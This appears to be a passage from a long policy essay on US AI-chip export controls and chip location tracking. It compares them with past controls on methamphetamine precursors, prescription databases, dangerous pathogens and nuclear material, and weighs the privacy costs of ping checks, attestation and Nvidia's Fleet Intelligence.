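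This matters to critics of government surveillance because a dominant supplier can require location checks in its contracts before any law does, and buyers have little choice. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would adopt the software if it helped to get orders approved. However, the requirement applies to businesses that rent out chips by the thousand, and in its statement Nvidia did not mention any check on what those businesses' customers compute.

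### Did smuggling lead to stricter rules?

The evidence that controlled chips reach China is strong enough to explain why officials worry, but it gives only a rough idea of how many. The most useful figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records, which is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling in 2024–25. At $40,000 a chip, that would buy 75,000 H100s, or fewer after paying for the rest of each server. Repeating the Grok 4 training run on 75,000 H100s would take about four and a half months. But trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and this comparison would miss chips smuggled through other countries.

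Other figures are harder to interpret. A JPMorgan report cited by NDTV Profit found that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the export controls began. A company can be billed in Singapore and have its chips legally delivered elsewhere, so the increase is a reason to investigate but proves little by itself. Introl reports that Chinese companies used more than 2,300 Blackwell chips through offshore rentals. The rentals circumvented the purpose of the controls, but Introl describes them as lawful at the time.

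The case that did most to move Congress involved Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that was already accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang admitted to an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, and the scandal prompted the push for stricter controls in the defence bill. Johnson cites reports that the former Megaspeed executive helped to arrange $12 billion of deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are allegations, and Megaspeed was still under investigation.

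The scandal probably affected the timing of the new measures more than their content. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act ten months earlier, and the National Law Review calls the November rule "long-awaited". The problem Heim described in ChinaTalk, of companies using chips they weren't allowed to buy, was also well known by then.

Evasion seems to have led officials to widen the controls. The first rules restricted shipments to China. When chips and customers went through other countries, officials extended licensing to those countries, then asked sellers to investigate data centres, and then asked data centres to investigate their customers. This is the second of the four routes from a rule to surveillance, in which a narrow rule fails and the authorities demand more information to enforce it. So far, they have demanded this information only from companies.

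Governments can also loosen controls. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after BIS issued it and allowed H200 sales in January 2026, despite years of reports about smuggling. Governments sometimes drop a control that people are evading, particularly when it is an important industry that is losing money. A draft reported by Tom's Hardware in March 2026 would have tied foreign orders of 200,000 or more chips to investment in American data centres and possible on-site inspections. The November rule relies on the customer's nationality and the destination instead of the size of the order.

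### National security or AI safety?

The official explanations all refer to national security, foreign policy or American technological leadership. The dates are consistent with those explanations: BIS issued its first chip rule a year before President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and it cites a 2018 export-control law as its authority for the November 2026 rule. Gamers Nexus, which investigated the black market in Nvidia chips, starts its timeline of the controls in August 2018, when that year's defence bill created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

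The design of the rules is better evidence of why they were adopted than the official explanations, which any government can write to suit itself. Under the new data-centre control, whether a company needs a licence depends on where it or its parent has its headquarters. A careful Chinese laboratory would need permission to rent a thousand H100s in Japan, while a reckless American one would not. A rule written to prevent accidents with advanced AI would presumably depend on how a developer tests its models. Congress is separately considering a proposed FRONTIER Act that would set federal safety standards for powerful models, according to Kasanmascheff.

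Some evidence also supports the other reading. Slowing China's progress towards advanced AI is an explicit aim of several rules, and people who fear advanced AI may welcome this for their own reasons. Johnson thinks the November rule reflects growing concern about AI's role in hacking and the design of biological weapons. IAPS criticised the January rule for weak enforcement, and Rehman urged American readers to press the Commerce Department to act well before the Chip Security Act's deadlines. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

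These people and groups support stricter controls, or at least follow them closely, but that doesn't show that they caused the controls. A vote of 369 to 22 takes a much broader coalition than the AI safety movement can supply, and the bills' supporters talk mostly about China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures in the defence package, wants each exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". The export rules would very probably exist in much the same form even if nobody had worried about AI safety. This is less certain for the Chip Security Act, because AI governance researchers were discussing chip registries by 2024 and may have helped make tracking seem practical.

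The motive may not matter much to the people whose equipment is tracked. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai object that if tracking became a condition for exemption from licensing, American regulators could in principle trace the servers of research institutions in Europe and Asia and see whether the chips were running. Those institutions would have no vote in American elections and few ways to challenge a decision.

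Alexander expects governments to adopt most of the unpleasant parts of Plan A anyway, "for stupid reasons", and events since he wrote have partly confirmed this. His argument answers the charge that AI safety is uniquely oppressive, but it doesn't show that the controls are harmless. A later safety law could build on them, because Nvidia would already have the location software and data centres would have records of who owns their customers. The main gap is domestic. The November rule covers chips sent to foreign data centres, so a government that wanted to register chips and customers inside the United States would still need separate legal authority.

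## What happened when governments controlled the supply of dangerous materials?

American chip controls began in 2022, too recently to show how far controls on a physical product eventually spread. Governments have controlled the ingredients of methamphetamine, prescription medicines, dangerous pathogens and nuclear material for much longer. Monitoring widened in all four cases. It reached ordinary people in the first two, because pharmacies sell methamphetamine ingredients and prescription medicines to the public.

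### Methamphetamine: from chemical suppliers to cold remedies

Methamphetamine is an illegal stimulant that a small laboratory can make. Most recipes need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold remedies. Both take a large and complex industrial process to produce, so few factories make them, and Congress has tried since 1988 to keep them away from illegal laboratories. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, trace the steps:

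- The law of 1988 covered both chemicals as bulk powder, but not as tablets.
- A law of 1993 restricted ephedrine tablets and gave the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) more power over suppliers.
- Laws of 1996 and 2000 covered larger sales of medicines containing either chemical, but exempted blister packs.
- Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states and then Congress restricted what each customer could buy in a shop.

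After each of the federal laws up to 2000, methamphetamine producers switched to whatever source remained unregulated.

The most effective step required no monitoring of the public. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) treats the closure as a natural experiment, because it was so large and abrupt that it probably caused any sharp change in the drug market just afterwards. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

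The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. They attribute the DEA's success to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and doubt that it could be repeated with cocaine or heroin (conclusion quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *It’s hard to change a market*, 2009).

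The later pharmacy rules were much more intrusive. Most state laws limited a customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Most also required identification, and 24 states made shops keep a logbook of buyers to stop them from evading the limit through repeated purchases. Federal law extended both requirements to the whole country in September 2006.

Dobkin and colleagues could measure the effect of these rules because states adopted them at different times. Their basic model is:

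Y_st = β × OTC_st + α_s + γ_t + ε_st

Y_st is an outcome in state *s* in month *t*, such as the number of laboratories that police discovered. OTC_st is 0 before the state restricted over-the-counter sales and 1 afterwards. The term α_s accounts for lasting differences between states, γ_t for changes that affected the whole country that month, and ε_st for everything else. β is then the change associated with a state's own rules. Fuller versions also allow each state its own trend.

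Police discovered about five fewer laboratories per state each month, a fall of 36%. Production capacity within a state fell less, by about 26%, because the rules mainly affected smaller laboratories. This was a benefit because the laboratories produce toxic waste. But the price of the drug hardly changed, and neither did the share of workers who tested positive. The estimate for workers was precise enough to make a change of more than a tenth unlikely. Hospital tests and arrests also showed no clear effect, though those estimates were less precise.

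This is probably because dealers replaced local supplies with methamphetamine from elsewhere, especially Mexico. The DEA estimated that American laboratories able to make less than ten pounds at a time supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine consumed in the country in 2004. The rules therefore achieved their immediate aim of reducing the number of laboratories, but not their wider aim of reducing drug use.

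The logbooks also gave police a list of names. Dobkin and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some departments visited the homes of people who appeared in them repeatedly. They note that if these visits made laboratories easier to find, the true fall was larger than 36%. In less than twenty years, the controls had moved from wholesalers of industrial powder to individuals who bought a lot of cold medicine.

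Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, according to *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but probably have little effect on drug use, because production may move out of state. People with colds may also end up with a worse medicine. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a study of a similar recording system in Western Australia, notes that the usual substitute, phenylephrine, is a less effective decongestant.

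The buyer logbooks are still compulsory. Even so, methamphetamine sold in the United States is now more than 90% pure, according to testimony to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025). That is about as pure as it was before the 1995 closure. Jones (2025), a federal public health official, reports that availability and overdoses have also risen over the past 10 to 15 years.

Of the four cases, this one best supports the critics' claim that enforcement pushes controls towards individuals. Each time producers evaded a narrow rule, lawmakers regulated the next source, until they were regulating sales at the pharmacy counter. They kept the earlier rules even when these failed to reduce drug use.

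### Controlled medicines: who can open the database?

Alexander compares AI chips to Xanax, whose sales are recorded in state databases. Doctors use these databases to spot patients who get the same drug from several prescribers. The databases also cover stronger medicines. Oregon's covers Schedules II to IV of the federal Controlled Substances Act, and Xanax is in Schedule IV. For each sale, the pharmacy reports the patient's name, address, date of birth and sex, and who prescribed the drug.

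How well the databases work depends largely on whether doctors have to use them. Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey (2018) studied patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, as states adopted databases at different times. Requiring doctors to check the database, which meant monitoring patients more closely, reduced signs of opioid misuse, and broader requirements reduced them more. The databases had no measurable effect where checking was optional.

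The checks may also have caused serious harm. Bokyung Kim (2021) found that heroin deaths rose after states made the checks compulsory, offsetting the fall in deaths from prescription opioids. The size of this effect is uncertain because illicit fentanyl was spreading at the same time and reached some states earlier than others. But the effect is plausible, because patients who are dependent on a drug may buy an illegal one when they lose their legal supply. Counting only prescription misuse would therefore overstate the policy's benefits.

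States have expanded both the use and the coverage of the databases. Many first allowed doctors to consult them and later required them to do so. Several have also added gabapentin, a medicine for nerve pain and epilepsy that isn't a controlled substance under federal law.

Police access to the records caused a separate dispute. Oregon's law allowed police to obtain them only with a court order based on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that they would contain evidence of a crime. But the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lets the DEA use an administrative subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance, to demand any records it considers relevant to a drug investigation.

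In January 2012 the DEA demanded that Oregon hand over about seven months of one doctor's prescription records for controlled drugs. Oregon refused, and a federal court ordered it to comply. That September the DEA issued two more subpoenas, for the records of one patient and two doctors, and Oregon sued. The American Civil Liberties Union joined the case with four patients and a doctor. They argued that the DEA needed a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and won in the lower court.

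A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, reversed that decision in *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017). It held that Oregon's requirement for a court order was invalid because it conflicted with federal law. The court did not decide whether the subpoenas violated the Fourth Amendment, because the patients and the doctor had no right to raise the question. They couldn't show that the DEA had asked for their records or was about to.

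This reasoning makes such searches hard to challenge. Patients may never learn that an agency has requested their records, and if they don't, they can't show that the request harmed them. The patients in the case said the possibility of a search distressed them and could affect whether they sought treatment. The doctor said an earlier investigation in Washington State had made him more reluctant to prescribe these drugs. The judges accepted that such fears were serious, but held that fear alone wasn't enough to bring a case.

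A federal court in Utah ruled that a DEA subpoena for one person's records in the state's prescription database did not violate the Fourth Amendment, according to *DEA SDT to Utah's prescription database was reasonable and didn't offend 4A*. The court upheld the subpoena even though Utah law required a warrant, and found that patients had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records.

Both states had expected police to use these databases in some drug investigations, so nobody had secretly repurposed them. But an older federal power overrode the protection the states had promised, without a new vote in Congress. The same could happen to a register of chip owners or cloud customers if the law creating it limited access but left existing subpoena powers in place.

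### Pathogens: checking the people in the laboratory

"Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers especially dangerous, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A 1996 law required officials to list them and regulate their transfer between laboratories. In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, and Congress responded with much stricter rules, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*.

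The new rules applied to individuals as well as laboratories. The Patriot Act of 2001 barred "restricted persons" from possessing or receiving select agents (NIH, *USA Patriot Act*). Restricted persons include people with serious criminal convictions. A 2002 law prohibited laboratories from giving anyone access to these agents without government approval. The FBI carries out the background checks, which it calls security risk assessments (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program*, 2005).

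Under the U.S. Code, a scientist with a clean criminal record could still fail the checks if any federal police or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of being a foreign agent. The suspicion doesn't have to have been tested in court.

By the late 2000s, the government had approved more than 14,000 scientists, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Refusals are now rare. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that it denied access to 18 people in 2024.

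Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure how the rules affected research by comparing the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola with the number on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules didn't cover. Before 2002, researchers published 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of American funding. Afterwards, they published three. For Ebola, the figure fell from 14 to six, according to Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Each paper therefore cost between two and six times as much as before. *Klebsiella* research showed no comparable fall.

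The rules probably caused only part of this. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, increased its spending on research into possible biological weapons from $53 million in 2001 to more than $1.6 billion in 2008. A thirtyfold increase in seven years would probably have reduced the number of papers per dollar even without the rules, because new laboratories are expensive and new teams take time to publish. *Klebsiella* was not a biodefence priority and presumably had no similar increase in funding, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the rules and the money.

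Scientists' accounts suggest the burden was still substantial. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that researchers had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Some researchers said their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that clearance to enter a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010, though the Army added requirements of its own.

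Dias and colleagues found that the numbers of papers and researchers both grew after 2002, so the rules didn't drive scientists out of the field overall. But researchers did leave more quickly than before. International collaboration grew in Ebola research and shrank only in anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria.

Nobody can say with much confidence whether the rules prevented an attack, because such attacks were already rare. Background checks also may not stop an attacker who has authorised access. The FBI blamed the 2001 letters on Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher who already had such access and who died before he could be tried. Officials have since added programmes that assess whether staff remain reliable, according to the National Academies. Researchers therefore face continuing supervision as well as an initial check.

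After more than twenty years, this monitoring still mainly covers people who work with the listed agents. Officials have added some agents to the list and removed others. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the rules cover synthetic DNA that encodes the whole genome of a listed virus but generally leave out shorter dangerous sequences. Officials have so far left this gap open, and closing it could bring many more buyers of synthetic DNA under scrutiny.

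### Nuclear material: from declared stocks to undeclared sites

Nuclear inspections are the usual model for proposals to inspect AI data centres. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each government declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then check the stocks by counting, weighing and sampling them, and use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving material between visits. For each period, they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

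MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 517 kg. It should have 520 kg, so 3 kg are missing. The gap may be only measurement error, but at a large plant such errors could hide the loss of enough plutonium for a country to make a bomb, which the IAEA puts at about 8 kg. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Chips would be easier to audit, because inspectors can count them exactly and each can carry a serial number.

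Even careful accounting can't reveal a plant that a government never declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without discovering a weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the work was at large undeclared sites, and some was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections hadn't covered.

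The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can usually demand access with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours at a site they are already visiting. They can also swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. Most countries have accepted the protocol, though it remains voluntary.

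So evasion led to wider monitoring here as well, but the wider rules still applied to governments, companies and research institutes. Members of the public don't buy enriched uranium, and ordinary household goods are little help in building a centrifuge plant. The direct cost is also modest for a worldwide system. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on safeguards, not counting what governments and plant operators spend to comply.

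The results are mixed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but supply controls are only part of the reason. Alliances and the difficulty of building a bomb also help explain the low number. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration, but they couldn't stop the country from testing a bomb in 2006. As Friedman argues about Plan A, detecting a violation doesn't give the government responsible a reason to stop.

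### When inspectors brought spies

The weapons inspections in Iraq also showed that governments can use inspections for espionage. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid weapons and documents from it, so UNSCOM asked friendly governments for intelligence and for help eavesdropping on the Iraqi units moving the evidence. Some of those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so information that helped inspectors find hidden documents could also help a foreign government find him.

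UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs, had installed cameras at Iraqi sites and a radio relay system to carry the pictures to Baghdad. Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post in March 1999 that American agents went beyond what UNSCOM had agreed to. He wrote that they hid equipment in the relay system and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had also tried to obtain information outside UNSCOM's mandate, including on Saddam Hussein's movements.

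UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and didn't return until November 2002. Inspections broke down mainly because Iraq obstructed them, but the spying made Iraq's complaints more credible. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

Washington spied on Iraq through the monitoring equipment itself, and this is the detail most relevant to an AI agreement. One verification design would send hashes to foreign inspectors, which could protect customers' data, but only if the recording devices did nothing else. Both countries would have to examine the devices before installation and check them afterwards. Iraq had no inspectors in America, so Washington did not risk similar treatment when it spied. Under a reciprocal deal between the United States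 and China, each government would know that its rival could spy in return or expel its inspectors, which is one reason to expect better behaviour.

### How similar are AI chips?

| Material | Suppliers | Substitutes | Final buyer | Who came under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Few factories, but many shops | Other ingredients and imported methamphetamine | Mostly people with colds | Distributors, then individual customers |
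| Controlled medicines | Registered manufacturers and pharmacies | Heroin and illicit fentanyl | Patients | Patients and doctors |
| Select agents | Laboratories, though most agents also occur in nature | Unlisted pathogens and, increasingly, synthetic DNA | Research institutions | Laboratories and their staff |
| Nuclear material | Few enrichment and reprocessing plants | Almost none for a nuclear bomb | Governments and companies | Declared plants, then related industry and research |
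| AI chips | Four leading American designers and one dominant manufacturer | Rented chips, older chips and, for smaller models, gaming hardware | Mostly companies | Exporters, data centres and the owners of their customers |

Today's AI chips are most like nuclear material, because few companies make them and other companies buy nearly all of them. If that lasts, the nuclear case suggests that monitoring will widen to more sites, suppliers and research institutes without reaching the general public. Chip controls spread to foreign data centres after smuggling, which fits this pattern.

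But a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Gaming graphics cards could then become an exempt consumer product that supplies the controlled ingredient, as the blister pack did. Even so, regulators might not need to record who buys each card. A methamphetamine producer can use the amount a few shoppers buy, while a large training run would need enough gaming cards for wholesalers to notice. A rule requiring reports of bulk orders would catch many such purchases and leave individual buyers alone, at least until training needed only a handful of cards.

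The pathogen rules are a better guide to restrictions on researchers, such as those in MIRI's draft agreement. Background checks on biologists are fairly limited in scope because the pathogens are kept in secure laboratories, and the government needs to vet only the people who enter. Similar checks could work for employees who handle a company's most dangerous models, but much less well for forbidden research done on a laptop.

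People who rent computing power or talk to a chatbot are more like the patients in Oregon. They don't own the controlled product, but a company may hold records of how they use it. Controls on chips don't have to create such records. If they do, a promise of privacy in the new law will protect customers only if it also binds the agencies that can already demand those records.

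## Can chips be tracked without watching what their users do?

A regulator can find out roughly where a chip is without learning anything about what it computes, but the chip's location doesn't show who is renting it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three tasks: checking where a chip is, who has access to it, and whether anyone uses it for a prohibited purpose. Checking location requires very little information about people, while checking use may require a record of their work.

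### Timing a signal

The most widely discussed way to locate a chip is to time a signal, or "ping". A trusted server in a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip sends a reply, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, which gives a maximum distance:

distance in km ≤ 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server. The chip may be much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the equipment along the way adds delay. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than it is, because nothing can carry the reply faster than light.

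Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km away, so a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply much faster to show that it was still in Vietnam. Using several servers helps narrow down the location, because each reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server.

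The chip also has to prove its identity. Otherwise a smuggler could send it to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to reply in its place. To prevent this, the server sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern AI chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, and developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

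However, someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A regulator would need to know whether the method still worked with millions of chips.

A smuggler can also leave a chip disconnected. The regulator would then know that the chip was missing, but not where it was. Chips also go offline for innocent reasons, such as repairs, so someone may have to visit the site or ask the owner to explain.

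Ping checks would be fairly cheap. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 a year each, and that updating the chips' software might cost less than $1 million. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, less than the price of 750 H100s. The operator would learn which chip had replied, when, and roughly where it was, but nothing about its user's work.

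### The Georgetown study

The most thorough comparison of tracking methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, explained the findings to his colleague Emily Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and reviewed five categories:

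- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning (GPS), estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping checks

Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. For example, GPS is easy to fake, and Transformer notes that its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls. The researchers recommend that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

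CSET then simulated the two qualifying methods in more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario. CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably combine ping checks with a small number of physical inspections.

Such a consistent result suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on one favorable assumption. But all 10 million scenarios come from the same model, so they would share any mistake in how it represents smugglers or inspectors. The simulation compares cost and detection, and doesn't measure privacy. Here the cheaper method is also less intrusive, since a ping doesn't bring an inspector into the building.

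Feldgoise still says that ping checks have "serious limitations". He expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but considers the deterrent effect unknowable. The scale of smuggling is also uncertain because investigators know only about the cases they have detected, and Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% remains hidden. One estimate he and Tavenner discuss is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about six times as many as the $3 billion gap in Malaysian trade records would buy.

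Two recent cases suggest how missing replies from chips could give officials a lead. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an earlier case, reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. If officials had expected regular replies from chips in Malaysia or India, thousands of missing replies would have been hard to overlook.

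Feldgoise says the goal is to disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. As with Plan A, officials who accept some missing chips don't need to search as widely.

### What other methods disclose

A physical inspection shows that a chip was in a particular place on a particular day. It needn't reveal what the chip is used for, though inspectors will see the building and may talk to staff. American officials have hidden trackers in shipments they considered likely to go to China, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging follows the shipment without the buyer's knowledge, but it stops being useful once someone separates it from the chips.

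Attestation is a cryptographic proof of a device's identity or of the software it is running. The chip measures its own firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and signs the result. A verification service compares this result with the manufacturer's reference values, which Intel calls "golden measurements". A match shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, without revealing anything about the user's data.

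A regulator could ask for broader attestation that also covered the programs a customer runs. Anyone with a list of known programs could then recognise the one in use. But attestation can also protect customers, who can use it to check that a cloud company's hardware is running in a mode that hides their data from the company.

Power, temperature and memory readings reveal more, because they change with the work. A training run may keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, while demand for a chatbot usually rises and falls with the time of day where its users live. An analyst might be able to tell the two apart without reading anyone's conversations. If a small company rented a whole server, a year of readings would also show when the company was busy and when its projects started and stopped. The readings reveal less when many customers share the same chips.

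Proofs about what a chip is computing vary the most in how much they reveal, because a system that reports only "yes" or "no" may still have analysed users' requests. The table ranks the methods from least to most revealing.

| Method | What it establishes | What it discloses about the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| Ping check | The chip's identity and its maximum distance from a server | Almost nothing |
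| Physical inspection | The chip's presence on the day of the visit | Little, unless inspectors look beyond the chips |
| Attestation | A genuine chip with unaltered firmware | Little, unless it also identifies the customer's programs |
| Power, temperature and memory readings | When the chip is working and how hard | The timing and scale of the work, and possibly its type |
| Proof about a computation | Whether the work complied with a rule | Anything from one "yes" or "no" to the underlying data |

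### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which collects much more than a ping check does. The operator of a data centre puts a small program on each server, and the program continuously sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia designed the software mainly to help operators find faults and idle machines. The program can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the code so that customers can check what it collects.

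Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* gives an itemised list and a reason for each item. The program records:

- the serial number and model of each AI chip
- the server's name, its private and public network addresses, and when it last started
- the operating system and the versions of Nvidia's software
- the size of the disks and how full they are
- processor speeds, temperatures, memory use and hardware errors

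Most of Nvidia's reasons for collecting the data concern maintenance. For example, it says it records serial numbers for warranty claims and inventories. In its introduction to the service, the company says the program collects only data about the machine and its condition. That would exclude the text a user types into a chatbot. The data could still reveal some commercial information, since an operator might name its servers after customers or projects.

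The operator sees the results on a dashboard, which also shows how heavily its chips are used. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* lists a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change. The American government will also receive location information during audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

Nvidia is setting up a team for global intelligence and national security, which may affect who uses these records. The team will work with intelligence agencies to assess risks involving Nvidia's products and customers, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Since the records will be in the same company, only Nvidia's internal rules or the law would keep the team from using them. American authorities may also be able to demand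 the records from Nvidia, as the Drug Enforcement Administration did with Oregon's prescription database.

Fleet Intelligence is less well suited to proving where a chip is. According to the user guide, operators assign their machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, so an operator hiding smuggled chips could give a false location. The public network address provides another clue, but an operator can route traffic through a different country.

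An Nvidia official said in 2025 that the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced the requirement without specifying how audits would verify locations or when customers would have to comply. The CSET researchers rejected inventory tools as insufficiently secure, so the security of the audits depends on whether they rely on timed signals or on what operators report.

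Another gap is that Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On those, it can check daily or on demand that each chip is genuine, and Nvidia's verification service returns a pass or fail.

### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Its supporters say this wouldn't let the government track chips in real time. In the version that the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* describes, the exporter would notify BIS if a chip turned up outside its authorised destination. Dorsey's article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), also supports letting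 companies choose the method.

The original bill would have covered more than location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a duty to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or "unauthorized use". This duty wouldn't necessarily require exporters to monitor customers, because they might learn of unauthorised use through a tip. But a cautious company might collect more information about its customers to avoid being accused of ignoring evidence.

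**Security.** Opponents fear that tracking would add security weaknesses to chips. This became a diplomatic problem in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied this. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* reports that its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware" that a secret way into a chip is always a dangerous vulnerability.

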